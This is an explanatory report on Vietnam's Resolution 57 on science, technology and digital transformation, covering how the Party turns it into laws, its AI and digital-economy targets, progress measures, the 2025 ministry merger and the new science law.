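# Vietnam's Politburo Resolution 57 on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation

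## What is Resolution 57, and what force does it have?

Resolution 57-NQ/TW is a decision by the Politburo of the Communist Party of Vietnam on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation (moving the work of government and business onto digital systems). General Secretary To Lam signed it on 22 December 2024. In it, the Politburo declares these fields the main driver of the country's development, sets numerical targets for 2030 and 2045, and assigns tasks to nearly every part of the state.

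Vietnam is a one-party state whose constitution makes the Communist Party the leading force of state and society. Every five years, a Party congress elects a Central Committee, which elects the General Secretary and the Politburo, a small group that runs the Party between the committee's meetings. The Prime Minister sits on the Politburo, and ministers, provincial chiefs and almost all deputies of the National Assembly, the country's parliament, belong to the Party.

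Resolution 57 has force because the officials who draft Vietnam's laws and budget are Party members. The Politburo's decisions bind them, and the Party controls their careers. The resolution is not itself a law, so a court cannot apply it, a company cannot claim a tax break under it, and a ministry cannot spend money on its authority alone. Vietnamese officials call turning a resolution into laws, decrees and budgets "institutionalising" it.

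| Document | Who issues it | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo resolution | The Party's Politburo | Binds Party members and Party bodies, including those inside the state | 57-NQ/TW |
| Law | National Assembly | Binds everyone | Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, 93/2025/QH15 |
| National Assembly resolution | National Assembly | Can have the force of law; often pilots rules that depart from existing laws | 193/2025/QH15 |
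| Decree | Government | Fills in the detail of a law | Decrees under the 2025 science law |
| Government resolution | Government | Mostly assigns work to ministries and provinces | 03/NQ-CP |

A Politburo resolution can matter a great deal. In 1988 the Politburo's Resolution 10, known as Khoán 10, let farm households contract for land and keep more of what they grew. A year later Vietnam was exporting rice, though price reforms also contributed. At a national conference on 13 January 2025, To Lam said that many scientists and business people saw Resolution 57 as a Khoán 10 for science. *Hỏi*, a question-and-answer handbook by Ngô, Huỳnh and colleagues that the Party's propaganda commission published in May 2025, reprints the speech.

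### The diagnosis, and why earlier resolutions fell short

The Politburo begins by listing failings. It says that progress has been slow and without breakthroughs, and that Vietnam remains far behind developed countries and has not mastered strategic or core technologies. It also says that institutions and policies have not met requirements, that the country lacks highly skilled people, and that many officials only partly understand what digital transformation involves. VnEconomy's *Politburo’s Resolution on science and technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2024) reprints the Government Portal's English translation.

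To Lam was blunter in his January speech. He said that scientists lose about half their time and effort to paperwork, that Vietnam spends less than 0.7% of GDP on research and development, and that some research projects are a disguised way of making money.

The Party had already issued resolutions on these subjects. In *Strong breakthroughs of Resolution 57*, former science minister Nguyen cites a Central Committee resolution of 1996, Resolution 20 of 2012, and Resolution 52 of 2019 on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Resolution 20 came from a plenum of the whole Central Committee, so its formal standing was if anything higher than Resolution 57's. Much of it had little effect, even though the National Assembly wrote it into the Law on Science and Technology of 2013.

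Nguyen gives the example of research funding. In 2012 the Party had already decided that the state should pay for research through dedicated funds, which can release money as soon as they approve a project. Despite this decision and a law passed by the Assembly, this did not happen for more than ten years, because nobody changed the budget rules. The financial authorities kept treating research like construction and required a project to be on the previous year's approved budget list before it could receive money, so scientists with approved proposals had to wait.

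To Lam also told the conference that the earlier resolutions had missed their goals, mainly because of how officials carried them out. Resolution 57 does not replace those resolutions. He called it a resolution "to implement the resolutions".

### The guiding views, and how open they are

The Politburo sets out five guiding views. The first ranks science, technology, innovation and digital transformation as the country's most important breakthrough, and the fourth calls for gradual self-reliance in technology. The other three matter more for how the resolution works in practice. One puts institutions ahead of people, infrastructure, data and technologies, and requires lawmakers to give up the habit of "if you can't manage it, then ban it". Another requires the Party's "comprehensive leadership" to grow stronger. The remaining one makes sovereignty in cyberspace, together with network and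 data security, an "inseparable requirement" throughout.

One English translation of Resolution 57 suggests that the Politburo wants the state to keep managing new technologies by means other than bans. The Communist Party of Vietnam's *Breakthroughs in the Development of Science, Technology, Innovation, and National Digital Transformation* (2024) includes a clause requiring new laws to "balance regulatory oversight with innovation encouragement". The Government Portal's translation omits that clause and gives the purpose of legal reform as "to stimulate innovation", so the line about bans can seem more liberal than it is.

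For much technology, Party leadership and cyber-sovereignty hardly conflict with the resolution's openness. The Politburo lets companies test new products under state supervision and accepts that research may be late or fail. It also promises to spare people from liability when a trial loses money for reasons outside their control. A firm testing delivery drones or a new battery can use these provisions without raising a political question. But the liability protection covers only economic losses, so it doesn't help a sociologist whose survey embarrasses a provincial government.

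Openness and security are in tension where the product is information. The Politburo wants at least three more of the world's leading technology companies to set up in Vietnam by 2030, and it wants foreign firms to build data and cloud centres there. It also wants large databases under Vietnamese sovereignty, home-grown social networks and a code of conduct for cyberspace. A foreign cloud or social media company will have to deal with both sets of aims when it decides where to store its users' data. The resolution does not settle such cases in advance, but security will probably prevail, because the wording makes it a condition that applies everywhere, while openness is a method that officials may apply more or less generously.

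### From the Politburo to the provinces

The final part of the resolution assigns the work. The Politburo created a Central Steering Committee to direct and check implementation, and a National Advisory Council with experts from Vietnam and abroad. It also gave orders to the Party's organisations inside the state. The Party group in the National Assembly had to lead the revision of the laws. The Party Committee of the Government had to produce an action plan, find the money and, with the Assembly's Party group, finish institutionalising the resolution by the end of 2025.

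The Prime Minister is also secretary of that Party committee, so he receives the Politburo's instruction as a Party official and carries it out as head of government.

The Government adopted its action programme, Resolution 03/NQ-CP, on 9 January 2025, eighteen days after To Lam signed the Politburo's text, and later amended it with Resolution 71/NQ-CP. According to the State Bank of Vietnam's summary, the amended programme closely follows the Politburo's seven groups of tasks and makes them more specific. Ministries and provinces must write their own plans with quantified goals and put the head of each unit in charge. They should aim for at least 25% of the leaders in every state body to have a background in science or technology. The programme also includes a rewrite of the 2013 science law, which became the science law of 2025.

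The legal texts come below that. In January 2025 To Lam put the year's quota at 27 laws and 19 decrees. By mid-2026, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Accélérer la percée scientifique et numérique* (2026), Party and state bodies had drafted and submitted more than 400 documents, including 30 laws and 70 decrees. The two sets of numbers cover different periods, so they do not show whether the Government met the 2025 deadline, but they do show that the Politburo gets legislation when it wants it. The ministries that would apply the new laws were merging in the same months.

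Every six months, the Office of the Party Central Committee must report on progress to the Steering Committee and the Politburo. Between reports, the Party follows tasks on an online tracker that also covers nine other resolutions. Each agency's results count in its annual appraisal. To Lam promised in January 2025 that slow work would be criticized and weak leaders would be removed immediately.

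### Who leads, and what follows from it

To Lam at first headed the Steering Committee himself (Tran, 2024, *General Secretary appointed Head of Central Steering Committee for Science, Technology Development*). Nguyen considers this one of the resolution's five breakthroughs. He writes that earlier steering committees often contained only representatives of government agencies, had too little power in the political system, and planned no further than their own terms of office. Science policy also needs the parliament, the Party apparatus and the provinces, and only the head of the Party can command all of them. Nguyen is not a detached observer, since he used to run the science ministry, but his account fits the funding story, because a General Secretary, unlike a science minister, can overrule the people who write the budget rules.

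The speed of early 2025 is some evidence for this view. It is hard to say how much of that speed was due to To Lam's chairmanship, because the Party was reorganising the whole state at the same time and much else was also moving fast.

Because the programme depends on To Lam's authority, it also depends on his attention, which could shift to other priorities. Subordinates who may lose their jobs over slow progress have an incentive to exaggerate their results. To Lam is now State President as well as General Secretary, and he previously ran the Ministry of Public Security for eight years, so few people inside the system are in a position to tell him that a favoured project is failing. Vietnam also has no independent parliament or press to expose such failures.

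This arrangement changed on 30 July 2026, when To Lam signed a Politburo decision putting Prime Minister Le Minh Hung at the head of a 31-member committee. *Kiện toàn nhân sự Ban Chỉ đạo Trung ương* (2026), in the Government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, lists the members. Public Security Minister Luong Tam Quang holds the second post, standing deputy head, and the science minister is a standing member, a rank lower. The other deputies come from the Party Secretariat, the National Assembly, the Government and the Fatherland Front, the Party's umbrella for mass organisations, so the committee still reaches well beyond the ministries. According to Tiền Phong's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng làm Trưởng Ban Chỉ đạo Trung ương* (2026), To Lam's reason for the change was to make implementation more effective and tie it to concrete economic and social goals.

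There is a practical case for the handover. The Prime Minister already chaired the Government's separate steering committee on the same subject, as Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Những chuyển động mới sau Nghị quyết 57-NQ/TW* (2026) shows, and one person now leads both. But the handover removes the feature Nguyen valued most, steady direction from the country's highest leader. He had asked for this to continue over more than a few terms, and it lasted nineteen months. It is less clear how much authority To Lam gave up, since he chaired the meeting that announced the change and the meeting's binding conclusions went out in his name.

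The security ministry's prominence may turn out to matter more than the change at the top. The ministry, which polices cyberspace, is also the standing agency of the Government's committee, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thông báo Kết luận của Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước* (2026), the official notice of those conclusions. It therefore now helps to run the programme meant to open up cyberspace.

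### Companion resolutions and the 14th Congress

Party writers group Resolution 57 with three Politburo resolutions that followed in 2025 and call them the "four pillars". Resolution 59 is about international integration, Resolution 66 about making and enforcing law, and Resolution 68 about the private sector. Resolution 57 depends on all three areas. Its new technology rules need a legislature that can write them quickly, its targets for business innovation need private firms with money to invest, and its plans for foreign technology need foreign partners. But the additional resolutions also mean more work for lower-level officials. A provincial leader has tasks to finish under Resolution 57 and the nine other resolutions on the Party's tracker.

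In January 2026 the 14th Party Congress, the Party's highest body, took up the programme in its own resolution. Two of its targets for 2026–2030, as listed by the Consulate General of Vietnam in Shanghai, closely match Resolution 57. They are a digital economy of around 30% of GDP and more than 55% of growth from total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain). The Congress named science, technology, innovation and digital transformation as the main drivers of a new growth model and gave priority to semiconductors and AI. Its three "strategic breakthroughs" are institutions, human resources and infrastructure. Science is not among them, so the Congress gave it slightly less prominence than the Politburo had, but it agreed with the Politburo in putting institutions first.

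### Counting finished tasks

On 1 July 2026 the Politburo held a national conference to review the resolution's first eighteen months. To Lam presided, and more than 568,000 people followed from 3,662 sites. Le Courrier du Vietnam reported that agencies had completed 1,245 of 1,469 time-limited tasks, or 84.8%. They had also dealt with 1,009 of 1,071 requests, on matters from administrative procedures to data governance.

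In October, Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Vietnam Accelerates Science-Tech Breakthroughs* (2026) put the Government's completion rate much lower, at "over 66% of assigned tasks". It did not give the number of tasks behind that percentage or mention the July figure.

The two percentages are unlikely to describe the same list of tasks. Because completed tasks stay completed, the rate could have fallen to 66% on the same list only if the list had grown from 1,469 tasks to nearly 1,890, or to more if agencies had completed any tasks since July. That is possible, since the July conference launched a 100-day plan against bottlenecks and a new committee tends to hand out new work. More likely, the counts differ in scope. The July figure covers tasks with a time limit across the Party, the Assembly and the Government, while the October figure covers only the Government and may include tasks that are not yet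 due. Government tasks are also harder because they involve budgets and procurement. This explanation remains a guess until both lists are published, and the two numbers do not establish a decline.

Some tasks are late. On 1 October the Prime Minister ordered the heads of ministries and provinces to clear the backlog themselves and to let no new tasks fall overdue, according to *Xử lý các nhiệm vụ chậm, muộn về khoa học, công nghệ* (2026), a report by state radio broadcaster VOV.

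Even a complete and honest count would show only whether agencies are producing the documents and plans they were told to produce, and roughly how punctually. It gives every item the same weight, so two tasks in the Government's action programme, rewriting the science law and promoting a national brand for innovation, may count equally. It also gives officials a reason to choose tasks they can finish. A high completion rate can accompany weak results, as the July review shows. It found that almost 85% of tasks were complete, but also that funds were being disbursed slowly, data quality was uneven, and plans were slow to become products that anyone could sell.

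To Lam seems to have seen the difficulty. In his conclusions of 30 July, reproduced in Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Thông báo Kết luận của Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước* (2026), he told officials to move from managing progress to managing results. He said each task should have a stated problem, a final product, a known user and a responsible person. Ten weeks later, the Government's headline figure was still the share of tasks completed.

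## What are its goals for AI and the digital economy, and how close is Vietnam to them?

The Politburo wants Vietnam to be among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. This is its only AI goal that can be checked against other countries, and the others have no numerical targets. Vietnam should gradually master strategic technologies, including AI, and build "a number of" advanced AI training centres. It should also develop AI applications for important sectors using big data, while the state builds large databases under Vietnamese sovereignty.

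Resolution 57 calls for Vietnam to master "some" technologies from a list that includes AI, semiconductors, nanotechnology, 6G and satellite communication, according to the translation that VnEconomy reprints. Vietnam could therefore meet this goal even if it fell behind in AI.

Vietnam's Government had already adopted an AI strategy in January 2021, before Resolution 57. The Ministry of Science and Technology's English version, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021), set a target of reaching the top four in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, by 2030. The Politburo raised that target to the top three.

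### Third in Southeast Asia, by which measure?

The Politburo did not name an index for its "top three" goal, and the choice of index makes a large difference. State media usually cite two indexes. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam Resolution 57 tech strategy drives innovation breakthroughs* (2026), Vietnam ranked 45th of 195 in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, up six places, and 40th of 93 in the 2025 Global AI Index, up 18.

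The British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles the readiness index, which assesses how well prepared governments are to use AI. In the 2024 edition, published around the time To Lam signed the resolution, Vietnam ranked fifth in Southeast Asia, behind Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to scores listed by the Indonesian data site Databoks. In the 2025 edition, Vietnam rose six places to 45th in the world but remained fifth in the region, behind Singapore (7th), Thailand (34th), Malaysia (38th) and the Philippines (43rd), and just ahead of Indonesia (46th).

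Oxford Insights seems to have revised the figures behind this ranking after the 2025 index came out that December. Cruz (2025) reported at the time that the Philippines was 49th in the world and ninth in the Asia-Pacific, and named the eight countries ahead of it. Vietnam was not one of them, so it was then sixth in Southeast Asia at best.

The overall rank is also a poor guide to research. Vietnam scored 47 for AI development and diffusion in the 2025 index, fourth among the region's six largest economies, after Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It scored 53.5 for policy capacity, more than 23 points below any of the other five. A well-written national strategy might therefore improve Vietnam's overall rank without any new research results.

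The Global AI Index is harder to use because VietNamNet gives Vietnam's world rank, 40th, but not the ranks of its neighbours, so Vietnam's regional rank can't be worked out. A different index has the same name. In July 2025, *Viet Nam makes remarkable stride on Global AI Index* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, announced that the country ranked 6th of 40 in a "Global AI Index" based on a poll by the WIN network. The poll asked people in 40 countries, including 900 in Vietnam, how much they knew about AI, used it, trusted it and worried about it, so a high rank is not evidence of strength in AI research.

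Patents are a closer measure of what the Politburo asked for. The OECD, an economic research body funded by mostly rich governments, ranked ASEAN countries by AI patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants in 2023. Singapore came first, Malaysia second and Vietnam third, so by this measure Vietnam was already in the top three when the Politburo set its goal. Vietnam does less well on investment. Singapore received USD 12.7 billion, or 80%, of ASEAN's venture funding for AI between 2015 and 2024, and Indonesia received USD 1.6 billion. The other countries, including Vietnam, shared roughly USD 1.6 billion.

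Vietnam ranks between third and fifth on the measures that relate to AI capability. If the Government does not choose a measure before 2030, it will be able to pick the one that ranks Vietnam highest.

### The plan that carries the AI goals

On 28 August 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed a new national AI strategy to 2030, with a vision to 2045. Its main change of approach, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chiến lược quốc gia về trí tuệ nhân tạo đến năm 2030* (2026), is that ministries and companies should design new products and procedures around AI from the start instead of adding AI to existing ones. The strategy repeats the top-three goal and adds a goal for 2045, to be among Asia's ten leading countries in AI.

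The AI strategy also sets many more numerical targets than Resolution 57. By 2030, Vietnam should have at least eight Vietnamese-language AI models, five shared national AI platforms and ten AI brands that can compete abroad, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026), which has to lead a task called "AI for banking". AI should also support every online public service. Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) reports economic targets that ministry official Nguyen Khac Lich added at the launch. The "AI economy" should make up around 6% of GDP, about 60% of businesses should use AI, and AI exports should reach around USD 5 billion. Every public employee should use AI at work at least weekly.

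These targets vary in difficulty. The export target is modest, since USD 5 billion is about 1% of what Vietnam exported in 2025. Weekly use by every civil servant is easy to order but is a poor measure of whether their work improves. How hard the eight-model target is depends on what counts as a model. A Vietnamese team can take a foreign model with public weights and train it further on Vietnamese text. This may be sensible, but eight such adaptations would not amount to mastering the technology. Nobody can measure progress toward the 6% target until the AI economy is defined.

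Two other plans from August 2026 cover the remaining AI goals. According to Viet Nam News' *National Data Strategy approved to drive AI, digital economy development* (2026), the national data strategy should lead to at least 150 Vietnamese AI products and services and 1,000 companies specialising in data technologies and AI. Viet Nam News' *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026) describes a training programme that would bring AI into all levels of education. The Politburo had set no figure for its "number of" training centres or its applications built on big data, so these plans at least make it possible to check some progress.

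### The digital and economic targets for 2030

The Politburo set a longer list of targets outside AI, and the table below gives their latest available values. Several come from VietNamNet or from two other state outlets, Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Resolution 57 Paves Way for Viet Nam’s Digital-Era Breakthrough* (2026) and Viet Nam News' *More effort needed to actualise Resolution 57* (2026). The others come from the UN's E-Government Survey, the World Bank, official Vietnamese productivity estimates and IMD, a Swiss business school that ranks digital competitiveness.

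| Target for 2030 | Value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy at least 30% of GDP | 14.02% | 2025 | National Statistics Office, in Báo ảnh Việt Nam |
| Top 50 in e-government | 71st of 193 | 2024 | UN E-Government Survey |
| Top 50 in digital competitiveness | Vietnam not ranked | 2024 | IMD |
| Online public services over 80% | 5,136 procedures listed, which is not a rate of use | July 2026 | Viet Nam News |
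| Cashless payment rate of 80% | No value; basis of the rate not defined | – | – |
| 5G nationwide | 93.4% of the population | Third quarter of 2026 | VietNamNet |
| High-tech goods at least 50% of exports | Roughly 40% of manufactured exports | Early 2020s | World Bank |
| Productivity over 55% of growth | Roughly 45–47% | 2021–2025 | Official estimates |
| At least five digital firms on a par with those of developed countries | No test set | – | – |
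| At least three more leading foreign technology firms | No official count | – | – |

The Politburo also wants Vietnam to rank in Southeast Asia's top three for digital competitiveness and e-government. In the UN's 2024 e-government survey, Vietnam ranked fifth among the region's six largest economies.

Some of these targets are hard to check because the Politburo did not say what to count. In the Vietnamese text, the 80% target for online services refers to use by people and businesses, so the number of procedures available online does not measure progress towards it. Viet Nam News quotes a Hanoi bank employee who used to queue from 5am for land mortgage paperwork and now books a slot online before going to the office. This is an improvement, but an official could reasonably count it as an online service or as a visit. For cashless payment, 80% could refer to the number of payments or to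 their value. The two rates could differ widely because small cash purchases are numerous but add up to little money.

The company targets have the same weakness. FPT and Viettel, Vietnam's best-known private and military-owned technology groups, are obvious candidates for the five leading firms, but the Politburo did not say whether they must match foreign rivals in revenue, technology or something else. It also wants three more foreign firms to set up headquarters and do research in Vietnam, which is a much bigger commitment than opening a factory. Báo ảnh Việt Nam names Intel, Amkor and Hana Micron in chip production, packaging and testing, and Marvell and Synopsys in research and chip design. Intel cannot count as one of the three, because it had been in Vietnam for well over a decade when To Lam signed the resolution.

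### A worked example: the digital economy

According to the National Statistics Office, the digital economy made up 14.02% of GDP in 2025. This figure measures value added, which is what a business earns from sales minus what it paid for the goods and services it used up. The office counts all the value added by digital industries such as telecoms, software and electronics manufacturing. For other industries, such as retail or banking, it estimates the share that comes from digital activity.

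The Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC), which ran digital policy until March 2025, put the digital economy's share of GDP at 18.3% for 2024, while the statistics office put it at around 13%. The gap probably comes mainly from digital activity in industries outside the digital sector, which nobody can observe directly. Depending on the method, a bank's app might account for a tenth of the bank's value added or half of it. The MIC was also responsible for making the digital economy grow, so it had a reason to prefer a method that produced a higher figure.

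The e-Conomy SEA report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company gives a third figure, USD 39 billion for 2025, up about 17% from 2024. This is the total value of transactions in online businesses such as shopping and travel. If a shop sells a USD 500 phone online, the report counts the full USD 500, but the shop's value added is only its margin. The report also leaves out electronics factories and most telecoms. Its total therefore isn't comparable with the statistics office's 14.02%, although the two figures often appear side by side.

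Vietnam's digital economy made up 14.02% of GDP in 2025, and the goal is 30% by 2030. To reach it, that share must grow by about 16.4% a year, since (30 ÷ 14.02)^(1/5) ≈ 1.164. If GDP grows by 10% a year, the Party's goal for 2026–2030, the digital economy must grow by about 28% a year.

The statistics office's series gives little reason to expect this. The share was about 12.7% in 2020, so between 2020 and 2025 the digital economy outgrew GDP by only about 2% a year. At that pace it would reach around 15.5% of GDP in 2030, roughly half the target. The 30% target would be much easier to reach from the MIC's figure of 18.3% for 2024, which would require the digital economy to grow about 8.6% a year faster than GDP. A change of method could therefore raise the share as much as several years of growth, so any sudden jump should be checked for one.

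After 2030, the digital economy won't need to grow as fast relative to GDP to meet the Politburo's targets. The Politburo wants it to reach 50% of GDP by 2045, and going from 30% to 50% in fifteen years requires it to outgrow GDP by only 3.5% a year.

### Which targets are close?

Vietnam had met one target before the Politburo set it. The Politburo asked only for "maintenance" of a score above 0.7 on the Human Development Index, the UN's combined measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. Vietnam's latest published score in December 2024 was 0.726, so staying above 0.7 should not count as an achievement of the resolution.

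Vietnam has nearly reached its 5G goal. By the end of September 2026 it had 60,034 base stations covering 93.4% of its people, according to VietNamNet. The state had increased the radio spectrum licensed to telecoms companies from 340 to 640 MHz. The American testing firm Ookla measured average mobile speeds of about 230 Mbps in September 2026, eighth in the world, up from 50.9 Mbps and 58th place in April 2024. The remaining 6.6% of people will probably be the most expensive to reach, since many of them live in the mountains. Use is also well behind coverage, with 27.2 million 5G subscriptions in August 2026, about one for every four people.

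The goal of ranking in the top 50 for e-government is within reach if recent progress continues. Vietnam rose from 86th to 71st between the UN's 2022 and 2024 surveys. Much of the necessary infrastructure is being prepared. Viet Nam News' *Accelerating Việt Nam's national digital transformation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Prime Minister approved a list of 79 shared national platforms, including the VNeID identity app and a national virtual assistant. The goal for high-tech exports also looks attainable, since electronics have been among the country's fastest-growing exports.

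The productivity target is harder to reach. Total factor productivity would have to supply 55% of growth, which is 5.5 percentage points if GDP grows by 10%, with extra capital and labour supplying the other 4.5. In 2021–2025 the economy grew by a little over 6% a year, and productivity supplied about 3 points of that. Reaching both the growth goal and the 55% share would mean nearly doubling productivity growth. The programme's own investments may make this share harder to reach at first. A new railway, for example, adds to capital during construction but raises productivity only once it carries people and goods.

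Among the targets with a clear measure, Vietnam is furthest from meeting the one for the digital economy. Vietnam may well declare the company targets met, because the Politburo specified so little about them.

By 2045 the Politburo also wants Vietnam to be among the world's top 30 countries in innovation and digital transformation, with at least ten technology firms on a par with those in advanced countries and five more foreign technology giants. In the UN intellectual property agency's 2026 Global Innovation Index, Vietnam ranked 43rd of 139, up one place in a year but still 13 places short of the top 30. It was third in ASEAN.

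### Whose exports are they?

According to VietNamNet, Vietnam ranked first in that index for high-tech goods as a share of exports. This helps explain why it ranks 35th for innovation outputs, better than its overall place. But foreign-owned factories make most of these goods. According to Vietnamese customs data, foreign-invested companies have for years accounted for more than 70% of all exports and nearly all phone and computer exports.

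The Politburo also wants self-reliance in technology, which the export target does not measure. The target counts the full price of each exported item. When a Korean company assembles a phone in northern Vietnam from imported chips and screens, the whole phone counts as a high-tech export, though Vietnamese firms may have contributed little to it. A few more large foreign factories could therefore raise the high-tech share of exports past 50% without making Vietnam less dependent on foreign technology. They would also raise the digital economy's share of GDP, since electronics manufacturing counts towards it.

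Such investment may still be worth pursuing, since South Korean and Taiwanese firms learned a great deal from making goods for foreign companies. The Politburo calls for partnerships in which foreign investors train Vietnamese workers and pass on knowledge, and chip design by Marvell and Synopsys may teach engineers more than assembly does. But the export share doesn't measure this learning. The value that Vietnamese-owned firms add to high-tech exports would be a better test of self-reliance, but the Politburo set no target for it.

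### The list of strategic technologies

The Government's main tool for self-reliance is an official list of what Vietnam wants to be able to make itself. The current version, the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 21/2026/QD-TTg promulgating the List of strategic technologies* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and replaced a list from June 2025. It has ten groups of technologies:

1. digital technologies, including AI, big data, cloud computing and blockchain
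2. next-generation mobile networks
3. robotics and automation
4. advanced biotechnology and biomedicine
5. advanced energy and materials
6. semiconductor chips
7. cybersecurity and quantum technologies
8. marine, ocean and earth technologies
9. aviation and aerospace
10. high-speed and urban railways

These cover 30 products. Twenty-two are supposed to be ready for the market, including Vietnamese large language models, AI cameras, 5G equipment, vaccines and drones. The other eight are longer-term or matter for defence, and they include specialised chips, quantum computers, small nuclear reactors and low-orbit satellites.

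According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the list no longer has separate entries for the metaverse, cryptocurrencies and large data centres, while high-speed rail, small reactors, green hydrogen and carbon capture are new or more prominent than in the previous list. Companies that want high-tech certification and the incentives that come with it will mainly use a separate, broader list of 70 high technologies and 100 products.

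Ministry official Luu Quang Minh said in VietQ's *Phát triển công nghệ chiến lược gắn với bài toán lớn* (2026) that Vietnam should choose technologies based on its own large problems rather than world trends. To assign tasks under a companion decision, No. 808, officials therefore start with a national problem, choose a product that would help solve it, identify the product's core technologies, and then name who will develop it and who will use it. Minh admitted that a list of technologies without tasks, money and a way to judge results would achieve little.

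The changes partly support his account. Dropping the metaverse looks like a move away from fashionable technologies, and Vietnam is planning a north–south high-speed railway that will need trains and signalling. Still, ten groups covering most of modern engineering are a lot for a middle-income country to master. Vietnam will have to choose among them later, when it sets budgets and assigns tasks.

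The ministry has also acknowledged that companies still invest little in research and that many research results never become products, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam shifts Resolution 57 focus from policy to strategic technology products* (2026). In October 2026 the Government set a target of at least 20 key strategic products for 2026–2035, according to Viet Nam News' *Government ratifies national science, tech, innovation restructuring programmes* (2026). That is two-thirds of the number on the list, and the deadline is five years later than Resolution 57's.

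## What changed in the ministries and the law in 2025?

In March 2025 Vietnam merged its science ministry with the ministry that ran digital policy. The merger had begun before To Lam signed Resolution 57. In June the National Assembly replaced the 2013 science law with a new one that carries out the resolution.

### The merger

On 6 December 2024 a Government steering committee issued Plan 141 to reorganise most of the central government. According to the legal publisher LawNet's summary, *Plan for the restructuring and streamlining of the organizational structure*, the plan kept eight ministries and ministerial-level agencies and restructured or merged fourteen others. It merged the Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) with the Ministry of Science and Technology, finance with planning, transport with construction, and agriculture with the environment. According to the law firm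 Tilleke & Gibbins, the number of ministries fell from 18 to 14.

Plan 141 proposed the merger sixteen days before To Lam signed Resolution 57, so the resolution did not start it. The plan carried out an earlier Party document, Resolution 18 of 2017, which called for a smaller state apparatus, and most of the plan's mergers had nothing to do with technology.

Some of the same people worked on the merger and Resolution 57. On 30 December 2024 the science minister, Huynh Thanh Dat, told a year-end meeting that his ministry and the MIC were preparing their merger and had worked with two Party bodies to draft the resolution for the Politburo, VnExpress reported. The drafters therefore probably knew that one ministry would soon handle most of what they were writing about. The merger's planners may also have known about the resolution, since both names they proposed for the new ministry included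 "digital transformation". Most likely, the Party was shrinking the state anyway, and Resolution 57 made use of the result.

On 18 February 2025 the National Assembly approved the Government's new structure. According to VnExpress, it also appointed Nguyen Manh Hung, then minister of information and communications, to head the ministry formed by merging his own with the science ministry. The merged ministry kept the name Ministry of Science and Technology and began work on 1 March.

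Its powers come from the Government of Vietnam's *Decree No. 55/2025/ND-CP* (2025). It took over the MIC's responsibility for post, telecoms, radio frequencies, the digital technology industry, e-government, electronic signatures and national digital transformation. It also kept the science ministry's older work, which ranges from patents to nuclear safety. The MIC's responsibility for press and publishing went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism.

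Responsibility for network security moved to the Ministry of Public Security, and Decree 55 gave the Authority of Information Security, part of the former Ministry of Information and Communications, at most three months to settle its affairs. The ministry that promotes digital services therefore no longer has the main role in policing them. A foreign telecoms company, for instance, will deal with the science ministry over frequencies and the Ministry of Public Security over information security.

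Decree 55 also affects two news outlets that report on Resolution 57. VnExpress, one of the country's most-read news sites, is a unit of the science ministry. VietNamNet had belonged to the MIC, and the decree prepared its transfer to the Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs.

### The ministry's first year

The ministry reviewed the merger on 13 March 2026. VJST's *Merging of two Ministries sets new foundation for Vietnamese science and technology* (2026), an article in the ministry's own journal, reports that the merger cut the number of units from 75 to 41, or about 45%. Staff numbers fell much less, from over 6,900 to about 6,289, or roughly 9%. One would expect this from a merger, because combining two legal departments removes a unit but leaves most of its work. Some of the staff reduction came from transfers, which may have moved people to other payrolls without saving the state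 money.

The review's figures for tasks completed on schedule are inconsistent. According to VJST, the ministry received 1,686 tasks between March 2025 and February 2026 and completed 1,447 on schedule, "approximately 71%". But 1,447 is about 86% of 1,686, and 71% would be about 1,197 tasks. The ministry may have completed 1,447 tasks in all, about 1,197 of them on time, but the article doesn't confirm this, so neither percentage is reliable.

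At the review Hung, a former telecoms executive, compared the ministry to a child that has survived its first and most fragile year. He left soon afterwards. By 30 June 2026, sixteen months after the ministry opened, the minister was Vu Hai Quan, an academic who had previously run Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *MST and World Bank strengthen research and innovation ties* (2026).

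### From pilot rules to a permanent law

In February 2025, two months after Resolution 57, Vietnam's National Assembly passed Resolution 193, which let researchers and officials work under temporary special rules while a full law was being drafted. On 27 June it passed that law, the *Law on Science, Technology and Innovation* (2025), or STI Law. Of the 438 deputies who voted, 435 supported it. The 73-article law annulled Articles 3 to 9 of Resolution 193 and replaced them with permanent rules.

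Resolution 193 was a pilot, but deputies made its approach permanent after four months. Few research projects could have started in that time, let alone failed, so deputies cannot have learned much from the pilot about how the rules on failure would work.

Most of the STI Law took effect on 1 October 2025, but its funding articles took effect on 1 July. These articles deal with the budget rule that had caused Resolution 20 of 2012 to fail. Under Article 63, ministries can base their budget requests on the number of projects they expect and the average cost of past ones, instead of on a list of approved projects. The state pays the money into research funds' accounts, and the funds can then support projects as they are approved. Researchers settle their project accounts when the contract ends, regardless of the budget year.

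### Checking results instead of every step

Under Article 5 of the STI Law, the state should manage research mainly by post-inspection. Officials should judge results and leave the methods to researchers. They may still require approval in advance "when necessary", as long as this does not hinder research. The National Assembly did not define "necessary", so cautious officials have some room to keep requiring advance approval.

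On 14 October 2025, the Government of Vietnam issued Decree 267, *Elaboration on some articles of the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation* (2025). Under the decree, a research body can change its working methods without permission if it reports the change within seven days. It needs approval to change a project's goals, deadline or total budget, and the authority has fifteen days to deal with the request.

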